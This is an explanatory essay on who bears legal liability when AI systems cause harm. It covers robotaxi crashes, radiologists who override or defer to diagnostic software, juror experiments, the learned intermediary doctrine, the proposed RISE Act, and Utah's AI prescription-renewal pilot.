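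Even that rule shouldn't cover every crash. A robotaxi that another driver hits from behind while it waits at a red light hasn't caused the crash. Rear-end collisions made up 88 of the roughly 180 injury crashes in Waymo's record, though the figures don't show which vehicle hit the other. The company would pay only for the crashes its cars cause. People would still argue about causes, but less than they do about carelessness or defects, and a robotaxi's cameras usually record what happened.

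### A professional standard for AI developers

Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science, thinks that Abbott and the product lawyers focus too much on the car, as a driver or as a product, and too little on the people who built its software. He asks whether courts should judge those people as they judge doctors.

In an ordinary negligence case, the jury decides what reasonable care required, but in a malpractice case it decides only whether the professional departed from the profession's customary practice, usually with the help of expert witnesses. It may not find the custom itself unreasonable. A doctor who follows a respectable minority school of thought generally avoids liability. Choi stresses that this standard is neither higher nor lower than ordinary care. Courts use it because patients die and clients lose cases even when the professional does everything right, and juries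 are too quick to blame someone.

Choi argues that an occupation should get this treatment when its work depends on uncertain judgement, bad outcomes are unavoidable, and society needs the service anyway. AI development roughly meets the first condition, because developers choose many of the settings for training a neural network by trial and error. It clearly meets the second. In 2024 Choi thought it did not yet meet the third, so he recommends strict liability for now.

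His precedent is aviation. In 1938 the American Law Institute classed flying as an ultrahazardous activity, which meant strict liability for crashes. Its reasons were that nobody could control aircraft as reliably as cars, that a falling aircraft does terrible damage, and that flying was neither common nor essential. As aircraft became safer and people came to depend on them, the strict rule gradually disappeared. Reliability did change who paid, but the change followed decades of improvement across the whole industry, not the record of any single airline.

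Choi expects courts to move away from strict liability as AI becomes part of everyday life. They would then apply the professional standard where experts still disagree, and ordinary reasonable care where experts have agreed on basic practices. Robotaxis are more a part of everyday life than most AI was when Choi wrote. Waymo says that anyone can now hail one of its cars in more than ten cities. Most riders could take an ordinary taxi instead, though the service may already be hard to replace for some blind passengers.

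Under the professional standard, blame depends mainly on whether the engineers worked as competent engineers do, and the system's record counts for little. A surgeon with an excellent survival rate can likewise be liable for leaving a swab in a patient. If Waymo's engineers tested the school bus repair on a handful of cases when others in the field would have used thousands, they fell short, even if the cars have never hit a child getting off a bus. This standard is closer to how people ordinarily assign blame than any rule about crash rates.

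The weakness is that the field may have poor customs. In a review for the online journal Jotwell, the law professor Rebecca Crootof agrees that strict liability is best for now but worries about what comes after it. OpenAI could argue that it exceeds custom because it does more than most similar companies to prevent harm, but a jury applying ordinary reasonable care might still find that it had done too little. She adds that judges choose the standard, and that their choice is hard to undo once it becomes precedent.

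In the Benavides case, a jury applying the customary standard would have had great difficulty faulting Tesla, because almost no other maker in 2019 had the road restrictions or driver-watching cameras that Tesla left out. There may be hardly any custom to apply to robotaxis, because so few companies run them without a driver. If asked what competent developers normally do near a school at drop-off time, an expert witness might have to describe what Waymo does.

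## The radiologist who disagrees with the software

Expert witnesses may have little customary practice to describe for robotaxis, but they have plenty to describe in medicine. Radiologists interpret medical scans, and patients who sue them usually allege that they missed something. *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports on nearly 400,000 malpractice cases over 30 years. Diagnostic errors featured in 71.3% of the radiology claims, compared with 27.6% in other specialties.

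Suppose a man arrives at hospital with stroke symptoms. Most strokes come from a clot, and a clot-dissolving drug can help, but it can kill a patient whose brain is bleeding. A radiologist therefore checks a CT scan for blood first. A program flags the scan as a possible bleed, but the radiologist sees no blood and says so. The man gets the drug, and the bleed leaves him with permanent brain damage. The program was right, but whether the radiologist was negligent depends on what competent radiologists do about such flags and how often the flags are right.

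### Custom and its limits

According to *A new standard of care for medical liability* (Healthcare Perspectives Blog, 2025), judges in New Jersey tell jurors to measure a doctor against the average physician, which is the customary standard that Choi described. This rule gives the radiologist a good defence if most radiologists trust their own eyes over the program.

American law is moving away from judging doctors by customary practice. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, cite a count from 2009 in which almost half the states had adopted a standard of reasonable care, which judges doctors by what they should do instead of what most of them do. In 2024 the American Law Institute, which writes the Restatements, adopted a similar standard for medicine. Aaron, Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, explain that juries may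 now sometimes override a custom that falls short of contemporary standards, but that many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

The best-known legal case against relying on custom involved two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928 they were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale sank the last barge in each tow. The weather bureau's evening broadcast had predicted strong winds, and the tugs could have sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater. Their masters didn't hear it because the only radios on board were their own private sets, which weren't working. Four other tows had taken shelter, partly because of a milder forecast that morning.

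Tug operators had not generally adopted radios. In the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand answered that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. He noted that a suitable radio cost little and was "reasonably reliable if kept up". His remark about a lagging calling went further than the case needed, since the court found no settled custom to override. One company supplied radios to its tugs, and the others left it to their crews. Later courts have still cited the case hundreds of times.

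Courts have been slower to apply this reasoning to doctors. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a 32-year-old woman lost her sight to glaucoma. Eye specialists did not routinely test patients under 40, whose risk was about 1 in 25,000, and her doctor followed that custom. Washington's Supreme Court found him negligent anyway, because the test was cheap and harmless. The American Law Institute now describes the decision as anomalous.

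A duty to use new equipment can still develop quickly. Froomkin and colleagues note that in 1910 a court in Washington State would not treat the failure to take an X-ray as negligence in itself, because witnesses said that doctors used X-rays only when taking extreme care. By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough to support a claim.

### From excuse to duty

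Suppose a program reads head scans better than radiologists do. Froomkin and colleagues define this as missing less disease without raising more false alarms, or raising fewer false alarms without missing more disease. At first the law would hardly change. Relying on the program would be a medical judgement like any other, and a court would ask whether a reasonably competent doctor would have made it. A doctor who gave unusual treatment on the program's advice would be taking a legal risk, because in many states the usual treatment would still define competence.

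As more hospitals adopt the program and its record grows, following it becomes a better excuse. Ordinary people may already accept that excuse. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 American adults judged a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and then harmed a patient. They generally did not think a doctor should be liable for following the system's advice to use a non-standard treatment.

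The same record then counts against a radiologist who overrides the program. A patient's lawyer can tell the court that the program is right more often than radiologists, that it was right this time, and that the radiologist overrode it. Froomkin and colleagues call this "a terrible malpractice risk". They cite a 1983 article on aviation, according to which a court may infer negligence when a pilot switches from autopilot to manual control in a crisis.

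Eventually, a radiologist who reads scans without the program will be negligent, like the owner of a tug without a radio. Cost is a weak excuse because a hospital can send its scans to a remote computer instead of buying a machine. Froomkin and colleagues expect every insurer and hospital to require the program soon after it is provably better than doctors. Doctors who rely on it will then face less liability than before, but relying on it won't protect a doctor who accepts a plainly ludicrous diagnosis.

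This could take longer than they expect, because the legal defence for respectable minority schools of thought might for years protect radiologists who prefer to read scans without the software. Froomkin and colleagues answer that the defence would not usually cover doctors who simply refuse to modernise when a technique is demonstrably better. It would still protect the minority, however, if the evidence is in dispute.

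Professional guidelines might not settle the matter either. Under the American Law Institute's new text, a doctor can use an authoritative guideline to show they took proper care, but a patient can't use one to prove the doctor didn't. A guideline that recommended the program would therefore protect doctors who used it more readily than it would expose those who didn't to liability. Medical Economics (2025) describes focus groups in which 18 American and European surgeons generally accepted final responsibility even when they used AI. They did not think the standard of care included AI yet, but many expected it to.

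Courts may also require doctors to use a technology before anyone has verified its benefits. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of babies' heartbeats during labour would halve deaths, intellectual disability and cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined that prediction, but patients kept winning malpractice cases over the monitoring. On the competence view, a doctor's duty to use a program should depend on independent tests in conditions like the doctor's own, and should weaken if later tests go badly.

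### The closed loop

Froomkin and colleagues worry that if the law makes doctors use a better program, hospitals will offset its cost by employing fewer radiologists and giving each one more scans to check. An overworked radiologist could catch absurd mistakes but not subtle ones, and would still take the blame for both. Fewer young doctors would learn to read scans.

The program then learns from records that it has largely written. If it consistently misreads an unusual kind of bleed and doctors treat patients accordingly, nobody produces the competing diagnoses that would expose the mistake, and the next version learns the same error. Froomkin and colleagues call this a diagnostic monoculture, and they fear that medicine could lose the ability to discover better treatments.

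Froomkin and colleagues consider several remedies. One would never treat doctors as negligent just for not using the program, but this would deprive patients of a better diagnosis, and hospitals would still want to save money on doctors. Another would make doctors consult the program but excuse them for overruling it unless they were grossly negligent. Froomkin and colleagues think this might lead doctors to overrule it too often.

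They would prefer a standard of care that requires both the program and a doctor who takes a meaningful part in the diagnosis. A radiologist who overruled the program would have to justify the decision in the ordinary way, and a patient could not win a lawsuit merely by showing that the program had disagreed. They admit that this would be expensive, that some patients might no longer be able to afford care, and that nobody can be sure it would produce enough independent diagnoses to train future programs.

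This remedy is closer to the control view than to the competence view, because a human must remain answerable however good the program becomes. Its justification is unusual, because if the program alone would do better than the program with a doctor, today's patients face a higher risk of misdiagnosis so that future patients can have better medicine. That may be a reasonable policy, but it is hard to defend to a patient whose doctor wrongly overruled the program. The remedy also depends heavily on what "meaningful" means. A radiologist with thirty seconds for each scan satisfies a rule that requires a human, but does little to prevent the monoculture.

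### A missed bleed before five sets of jurors

In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how jurors would treat a radiologist who disagrees with a program. They recruited 1,334 adults from the general public. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and 682 about one who had missed a cancer. The researchers randomly assigned the people in each group to one of five versions of the story and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. They counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

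| What the participants read | Sided with the patient: bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and has a 1% false omission rate | 34% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and has a 50% false discovery rate | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In both stories, more participants sided with the patient when the AI had correctly flagged the abnormality that the radiologist missed. In the bleed story, the increase was nearly 17 percentage points compared with no AI. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, the radiologist did no better than with no AI, unless participants learned the AI's error rate. Without that information, the share siding with the patient in the bleed story fell from 56.3% to 50%, a drop that could easily be chance.

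The error rates made a large difference in the bleed case and a much smaller one in the cancer case. If the five cancer groups were equal in size, each had about 136 people, so differences of 6 or 7 points could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people may have thought differently about how serious the two conditions and their outcomes were.

The participants also read a short account of a case instead of hearing a trial. In a real malpractice trial, experts would testify about what competent radiologists do, and the jurors would discuss the case. Most cases settle before trial, although the lawyers negotiating the settlement will have some idea of how jurors react. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) note in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that court-appointed experts decide liability in some countries. The views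 of American jurors may count for little there.

### False omissions and false discoveries

The false omission rate is the share of scans the program leaves unflagged that do contain a bleed. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged scans that don't. Suppose a hospital runs a program on 1,000 head scans, with these results:

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 50 | 100 |
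| Not flagged | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

One program can have both of the rates in the study, a false discovery rate of 50% (50 out of 100) and a false omission rate of 1% (9 out of 900).

The program misses 9 of the 59 bleeds, about 15%, even though its false omission rate is 1%. That rate is the share of unflagged scans that contain a bleed, and it is low mainly because most patients have no bleed. A program that never flagged anything would have a false omission rate of only 5.9% on these scans.

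Overall accuracy is even less informative. The program classifies 941 of the 1,000 scans correctly. A program that never flagged anything would also classify 941 correctly, but it would find none of the bleeds, while this one finds 50.

Both rates also depend on which patients the hospital scans. Suppose it uses the same program on 1,000 routine scans, of which only 10 show a bleed. If the program detects bleeds and raises false alarms as often as before, it will flag 8 or 9 of the bleeds and about 53 healthy brains. About 86% of its flags will be false, and its false omission rate will be below 0.2%. A lawyer who quotes either figure to a jury should therefore show that it comes from patients like the one who is suing. A hospital's overall false discovery rate could make the program's flags look worthless even though half of them are right in stroke patients.

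### Testing the jurors' leniency

When the program had flagged the bleed, disclosing its 50% false discovery rate cut the share siding with the patient from 72.9% to 48.8%. The share was 56.3% for a radiologist with no AI, a difference from 48.8% that could be chance. Participants who were told the rate therefore treated a radiologist who ignored a warning about as leniently as one who never received one.

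Part of this leniency makes sense. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right. If they assumed the flag was almost certainly correct, they would have judged the radiologist too harshly, and learning the 50% figure corrected that.

Hindsight also works against radiologists. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, and jurors can see it for themselves, it is hard to convince them that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it. A flag from a program makes this worse, because jurors hear about the one flag that turned out to be right but not about the false flags the radiologist correctly dismissed, since those patients had nothing to sue over.

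But a flag that is right half the time is a strong warning. In the 1,000 scans above, 5.9% of patients overall had a bleed. Among flagged patients the rate was 50%, more than eight times as high.

A radiologist who sees no blood on a flagged scan has some evidence against a bleed, so the chance of one is now less than 50%. Suppose radiologists miss 1 in 10 of the bleeds that the program flags and never see blood that isn't there. Of the 100 flagged scans, they will find bleeds on 45 and report no blood on the other 55, 5 of which have a bleed. When the radiologist disagrees with the flag, the chance of a bleed is about 1 in 11. At those odds, nobody should give a drug that can kill a bleeding patient if a better check is available.

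A colleague who spent ten minutes on each of the 55 disputed scans would need a little over nine hours and could find up to five bleeds. Courts usually judge negligence by whether a precaution costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent, a test that goes back to another of Judge Hand's opinions. Nine hours of a radiologist's time costs far less than five deaths or brain injuries, so failing to get a second look would be careless, even though 50 of the 55 flags are false. Likewise, the tug masters who took shelter in 1928 acted on a forecast that only hinted at bad weather.

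Most stroke patients need the drug quickly, and a false alarm that delays it can also cause brain damage. A radiologist who can't find a colleague in time may reasonably have to decide alone. The 50% false discovery rate therefore excuses disagreeing with the flag, but not dismissing it and doing nothing more. Jurors should also ask what the radiologist did after seeing the flag, which the rate doesn't measure.

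The 1% false omission rate had an equally large effect, cutting the share siding with the patient from 50% to 34% when the program had also missed the bleed. There is a good argument behind this too. If a program that rarely misses bleeds missed this one, it was probably hard to see, and competent radiologists might well have missed it. But this argument depends on what share of bleeds the program misses, which a false omission rate doesn't measure. A miss is much weaker evidence that the bleed was hard to see if the program overlooks 15% of bleeds than if it overlooks 1%. It is also weaker if programs miss bleeds that people find easy.

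The program's low rate of missed bleeds also does not excuse a radiologist who stopped checking the scans. If radiologists trusted the program on all 900 unflagged scans, they would miss all nine bleeds among them. If they read those scans as carefully as before, they might find most of them.

The researchers suggest a simpler explanation, that reminding people AI makes mistakes may make them less likely to blame a radiologist for one. That would explain why both disclosures helped the radiologist, even though a 1% error rate sounds impressive and a 50% error rate sounds poor. Because the study used only one value for each rate, it can't show whether people responded to the numbers or to any mention of error. If a 5% false discovery rate had made them just as lenient, that would suggest they were ignoring the number.

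### Reading the scan twice

In the researchers' second experiment, described in the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 people read about a 50-year-old stroke patient much like the man in the hospital. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the program's flag. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the program and then again with the flag. In both versions, the program correctly flagged bleeding, but the radiologist reported none and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

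In a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had read it twice.

AJMC (2026) points out that the result may not carry over to cases where the program also misses the bleed. In AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, the researchers say that a first reading without the program should in theory make radiologists more accurate by keeping them from fixing on its answer, though it may take longer. But this experiment measured only what jurors thought, not whether the extra reading helps patients.

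Both radiologists also looked at the scan once after seeing the flag. The extra reading came before the flag, so it wasn't a response to the warning, but it is some evidence of care because it shows that the radiologist formed an independent opinion. However, a radiologist who has already written "no bleeding" may be reluctant to change it, and the second reading may be little more than a glance. A hospital that adopts double reading mainly to impress jurors could get the legal benefit without improving patient care. To find out whether patients benefit, researchers would have to compare how many bleeds radiologists find with one reading and with two.

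The pressure on radiologists can also lead to the opposite error. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird warns that the consequences of wrongly disagreeing with AI are so severe that radiologists have an incentive to agree with it. Patients then undergo needless tests and worry, and everyone pays for the tests. In the 1,000 scans above, a radiologist who never dismissed a flag would send 50 patients without a bleed for further checks, which would delay the stroke drug for some of them.

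### When to defer

The case for deferring to a program that is more accurate than the doctor is that patients will do better on average when the doctor follows it. Froomkin and colleagues say that once a program's record is significantly better than most humans', under medical ethics most doctors should arguably rely on it even when they think their own diagnosis is better. Feeling sure is not a good reason to overrule the program, because doctors also feel sure when they are wrong.

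A doctor can't tell from the overall record alone what to do in a disagreement. Suppose the program is wrong on 5% of scans and the doctor on 10%, and their mistakes are independent. If each scan has only two possible answers, they will disagree on 140 of every 1,000 scans. The program will be right in 95 of those disagreements and the doctor in 45. Always deferring to the program would therefore cut the doctor's mistakes from 100 to 50 per 1,000 scans.

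Suppose the doctor overrules the program in only 28 of the disagreements, where they have a particular reason to think it wrong, and is right in 21. They correct 21 of the program's mistakes and add 7 of their own, leaving 36 in total. Overruling the program therefore helps whenever the doctor is right in more than half of the cases they choose, even though the doctor is worse overall. This assumes that both kinds of mistake do the same harm. But missing a bleed does much more harm than ordering an unnecessary check, so a doctor needs a much better reason to dismiss a flag than to order a check that the program didn't suggest.

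A good reason to overrule the software is usually information it had no access to. Froomkin and colleagues describe a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated patients with asthma as low risk, so a hospital that followed it would have sent them home. But asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals had been putting these patients straight into intensive care, where most of them survived, and the network had learned only that they survived. The network was generally more accurate than older methods, but a doctor who knew about the intensive care would have been right to overrule it on these patients.

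A head-scan program could make an equally dangerous mistake with no such obvious sign. Froomkin and colleagues point out that engineers can trace every calculation in a neural network and still be unable to explain its answer briefly. A doctor can ask a human colleague whether the bright patch might be an old calcification and hear an argument in reply, but can't rely on the program to give its real reasons. In court, a hospital that relied on the program could cite little more than what Froomkin and colleagues call its "overall batting average". A patient might answer that the program does worse than humans on people like them, and the hospital couldn't use the average to refute this.

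A radiologist can't fully explain how they recognise a bleed either. People readily give reasons for what they saw, but Froomkin and colleagues caution against assuming that those reasons are accurate. Doctors also use treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. It seems fair to hold the program to the same standard as those treatments, which is good evidence of results in patients like this one. Being able to inspect the program's reasons matters most where that evidence is thin, for example when the hospital has a new scanner or the patient has a rare condition.

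Froomkin and colleagues add in a footnote that a doctor who believes the program's diagnosis is wrong has a duty to step in. This seems to conflict with their advice to defer even when a doctor prefers their own diagnosis, but the two are consistent if stepping in requires a specific reason. A radiologist who knows, for example, that the patient moved during the scan or that the flagged patch was already there on last year's images can overrule the program and write the reason in the notes, where a colleague can check it before anyone gives the drug. A radiologist who simply sees no blood has a weaker case and, with a flag that is right half the time, should ask for a second reading.

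## Software used through a doctor, and software that replaces one

When a radiologist wrongly overrules a program, or wrongly defers to it, the patient will usually sue the radiologist or the hospital. Suing the program's maker is harder, partly because of a rule that American courts developed for prescription drugs.

### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

A manufacturer must normally warn users of its product about dangers they couldn't be expected to spot. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug or device can meet this duty by warning the doctor. The name comes from *Sterling Drug v. Cornish*, a 1966 federal appeals court decision. A woman had taken chloroquine for arthritis, and it damaged her eyesight. The court called her doctor a learned intermediary between her and the company, so a proper warning to doctors would have been enough, but the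 company lost because it had not given one.

The doctrine assumes that the doctor knows the product, including technical warnings that would mean little to a patient, and decides independently whether to use it. It also assumes that the doctor knows the patient, and so can notice that he has weak kidneys or already takes something that would react badly with the new drug. If the maker warns the doctor adequately and the doctor ignores the warning, the patient has a claim against the doctor but no failure-to-warn claim against the maker. The maker can still be liable if its warning was inadequate or its product was defective.

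Courts sometimes don't let a manufacturer rely on having warned the doctor when the doctor plays little part in the decision. *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022) describes a 1985 case in which the highest court in Massachusetts ruled this way because the prescribing doctor had a "relatively passive role". The patient had taken a contraceptive pill whose booklet did not mention the risk of stroke. The article also cites a suggestion that the same reasoning could apply to software that reads a scan and makes the diagnosis, leaving the doctor only to pass it on.

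### What reliability does to the doctrine

Suppose a program that looks for diabetic eye disease misses 5 cases in 100, while the doctor who uses it would miss 15. The maker tells the doctor about the 5%, but she can't do much with the figure because it doesn't show which patients the program will get wrong. If the maker of a drug warned her that it harms people with weak kidneys, she would know which patients to keep off it.

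The doctor could also read every photograph herself, but if the program was usually right when they disagreed, after a few years she would have good reason to stop trusting her own reading. A court that finds a doctor negligent for overruling a good program can hardly also treat her as someone whose independent judgment relieves the program's maker of the duty to warn patients.

Defenders of the doctrine can reply that doctors don't check drugs either. A doctor relies on trials to know that chloroquine works, and uses her independent judgement to choose it for a particular patient. She might likewise exercise judgement by choosing to use a program, even one that reads photographs much better than she does. This is a good reply when the doctor chooses the program, but a hospital may buy the software and run it on every scan. In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest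 doctors' group in the United States, adopted a policy that covers such cases. The AMA wants hospitals, insurers and technology vendors to be responsible for harmful errors when they require the use of a specific AI product (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs' AI angst*).

The doctor's knowledge of the patient remains useful even when the program is excellent, because a photograph may not show that the patient had laser treatment last year. Courts could therefore keep the doctrine for warnings that depend on this knowledge, such as "do not use on patients who have had laser treatment", and drop it for warnings about how often the program misreads a photograph. Patients can act on warnings about misreadings at least as well as doctors can, by asking for another opinion.

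### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act) in the U.S. Congress on 12 June 2025. It would protect AI developers from civil claims over errors their products make when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses them to serve a client. The bill goes much further than the learned intermediary doctrine, which defeats only the claim that the maker should have warned the patient. It would also defeat most claims that the product was defective or the developer careless.

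To qualify, a developer must publish a model card and a model specification before release and keep both up to date. The model card describes the training data, tests, performance figures and known limits. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the system's behavior, including any hidden from users. The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must give written reasons for doing so. It must also tell professionals clearly about known failures and suitable uses.

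The developer then has 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure. It loses its immunity for missing the deadline only if the delay causes harm after that date. Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its program misses bleeds on images from a new scanner. If it says nothing and such a miss harms a patient on 20 March, the developer seems to keep its immunity unless its silence was reckless.

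The immunity covers ordinary carelessness, but not recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. It also doesn't cover use outside professional services, so someone who asks a chatbot about their own scan could still sue. The bill's definition of an error includes failing at a task that the product "expressly or implicitly represents itself as capable of performing", so a developer that unknowingly oversold its program would apparently be immune.

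The bill gives professionals no immunity, so a doctor would still have to meet the standard of care. It describes professionals as people who exercise independent judgement when they use tools and are obliged to understand what those tools can do.

The immunity requires a model card with performance figures, but the bill doesn't say how good those figures must be. The developer of a program that misses 20% of bleeds would get the same protection as the developer of one that misses 2%, as long as both reported their figures honestly. One argument for this approach is that it would be hard to write a minimum score for a product that doctors, lawyers and accountants all use, and that professionals with honest figures can choose the better program. But a developer only has to disclose the failures it knows about, so one that tests less has less to disclose. The bill requires model cards to be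 at least as rigorous as those of other companies in the industry, but that helps only if the industry tests properly.

A strong record would also leave the patient worse off, because it gives the doctor a better excuse for relying on the program. If the court accepts that excuse and the developer is immune, the patient has nobody left to claim from, except perhaps the hospital.

The RISE Act went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Lummis introduced it, and Congress has not passed it. A tracker of selected AI legislation by the law firm Steptoe (2026), last updated on 3 August, listed only one law as enacted, a 2025 act on intimate images. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The AMA now wants the opposite, with legislation that protects doctors who use AI products as intended and adequate liability insurance carried by AI companies.

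### An eye test that no eye doctor reads

Some software gives patients a result without a doctor interpreting it first. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, often before the patient notices anything. LumineticsCore, made by the American company Digital Diagnostics, lets a family doctor's practice test for this damage. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or being tested again in a year. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2018, under its earlier name IDx-DR, as the first device to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image.

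The FDA based its decision on a trial at ten primary care sites. The software identified 173 of the 198 patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't. Of all 581 patients it cleared, 25 (about 1 in 23) had more than mild disease.

Digital Diagnostics carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the device's diagnoses when clinics follow the instructions. Its founder, the eye specialist Michael Abràmoff, has argued that the maker of an autonomous system should be responsible for its performance. The reasoning is sound, because a family doctor who can't read a retinal photograph has no way to catch a mistake. The AMA has said since 2019 that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for misdiagnoses.

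The company could mean by "accepting liability" that it will pay for every missed case, or only for careless misses, as an eye specialist would have to. Malpractice insurance points towards the second meaning. The difference matters to the 25 people in the trial, because an eye specialist who misses a faint sign of disease isn't necessarily negligent.

### Utah's prescription renewals

In October 2025 Utah signed a 12-month agreement with the company Doctronic that lets its AI renew prescriptions. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) describes the process. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software checks a database of past prescriptions, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and then either approves the renewal or passes the case to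 a doctor. The software can renew about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions, but it can't renew controlled substances, start a new treatment or change a dose.

Doctors check renewals closely at first and less over time. Under the original plan, a doctor licensed in Utah would review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the review would come afterwards. After that, doctors would check only 5–10% of renewals each month. Utah later changed the requirements for leaving the first phase. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own, and the office must approve the move to the next phase.

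Counting renewals by drug group makes sense because the system may be more reliable with some drugs than others, but the groups may be too broad. The agreement's drug list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause dangerous bleeding. If the groups follow those classes, 250 renewals that were mostly aspirin would provide little evidence of the system's reliability with apixaban. Even 250 renewals of the same drug with no dangerous errors would be consistent with a true rate of such errors of up to about 1.2%.

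In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. This was a fair answer at the time, but it supported relying on the doctor's review, not on the software.

The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, in early results, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they disagreed, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. Approval by either doctor is a generous standard for correctness. The software also erred towards caution, since doctors thought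 31% of the cases it passed to them hadn't needed their review.

These figures measure agreement rather than safety. The doctors judged each renewal only on the information the software had collected, and a patient may not know or mention that their kidneys have started to fail. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that such information matters most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic handles. But it also notes that pharmacists and online clinics already renew prescriptions without full medical records, and that an estimated 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines.

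Doctronic's best-known figure is weaker still as evidence. Fortune (2026) reports the company's statement that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. According to the agreement, that figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations and measures how often the system's treatment plans agreed with clinicians'. The top diagnosis matched in only 81%. The study concerned a different task from renewing prescriptions, and both of Doctronic's founders were among its authors. The software went into use before its competence had been verified, though the state has since begun an independent evaluation that may yet verify it.

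Utah agreed not to act against Doctronic for practising medicine without a licence, and not to discipline doctors merely because their names appear on the AI's prescriptions. Patients kept every right to sue. Yet until at least May 2026, Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office asked Doctronic to remove the malpractice clause and to stop applying the cap to renewals. It now bars companies in the scheme from using broad disclaimers of this kind and requires them to insure themselves or hold malpractice cover that includes the AI.

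Doctronic does have such a policy. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK that if patients come to harm, "we will take the risk". Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts haven't settled whether the company would be held to a doctor's duties, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

Every renewal carries the name of a human doctor, whom the office describes as an accountable practitioner. In the third phase, that doctor would see at most one renewal in ten, and so would have no control over most of the prescriptions that carry their name. Naming the doctor therefore only appears to fit the control view.

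A model law from the Cicero Institute, an American policy group, would remove the named human altogether. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a state would license the company itself as a health care provider, with a provider's duties to its patients. The company would get a full licence once its AI performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. This is very close to the competence view, except that if the state didn't decide on a two-year provisional licence within 90 days, the company would get one on the basis of its own sworn statement. Idaho and Iowa considered earlier versions in 2026 and passed neither.

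### Strict liability where software replaces the doctor

Frank Pasquale, a professor at Brooklyn Law School, proposes in Brookings' *When medical robots fail* that the patient should have to prove negligence if software assists a professional, but that the maker should be strictly liable if the software replaces the professional.

Pasquale gives the example of software that warns doctors when two drugs interact badly. If a warning is wrong, he thinks the patient should be able to sue both the doctor and the maker, but would have to show that the maker had been careless, perhaps by not updating its data. If the software instead blocks the prescription, the doctor can't override it, and the patient needed both drugs, the maker should pay even if it took every care. Pasquale thinks this would push makers to keep improving their software and discourage them from automating too early, and he argues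 that a human in the loop might have prevented the harm.

Suppose that Ruth, who has diabetes, loses the sight in one eye, a loss worth $600,000, because a test missed her eye disease. In one version, an eye doctor reads her photographs with a program that marks suspicious spots, and neither the program nor the doctor finds any. In the other version, an autonomous device at her family doctor's practice clears her, and nobody reviews her photographs. In both versions, everyone took reasonable care and the maker had published the software's error rate.

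| Rule | Ruth's eye doctor uses a program | A device tests Ruth alone |
|---|---|---|
| Present American law | Probably nobody pays | The maker pays if she proves a defect, or if it has promised to |
| RISE Act | Nobody pays, and the maker is immune | As under present law, if the immunity doesn't apply |
| Pasquale's rule | Nobody pays | The maker pays |
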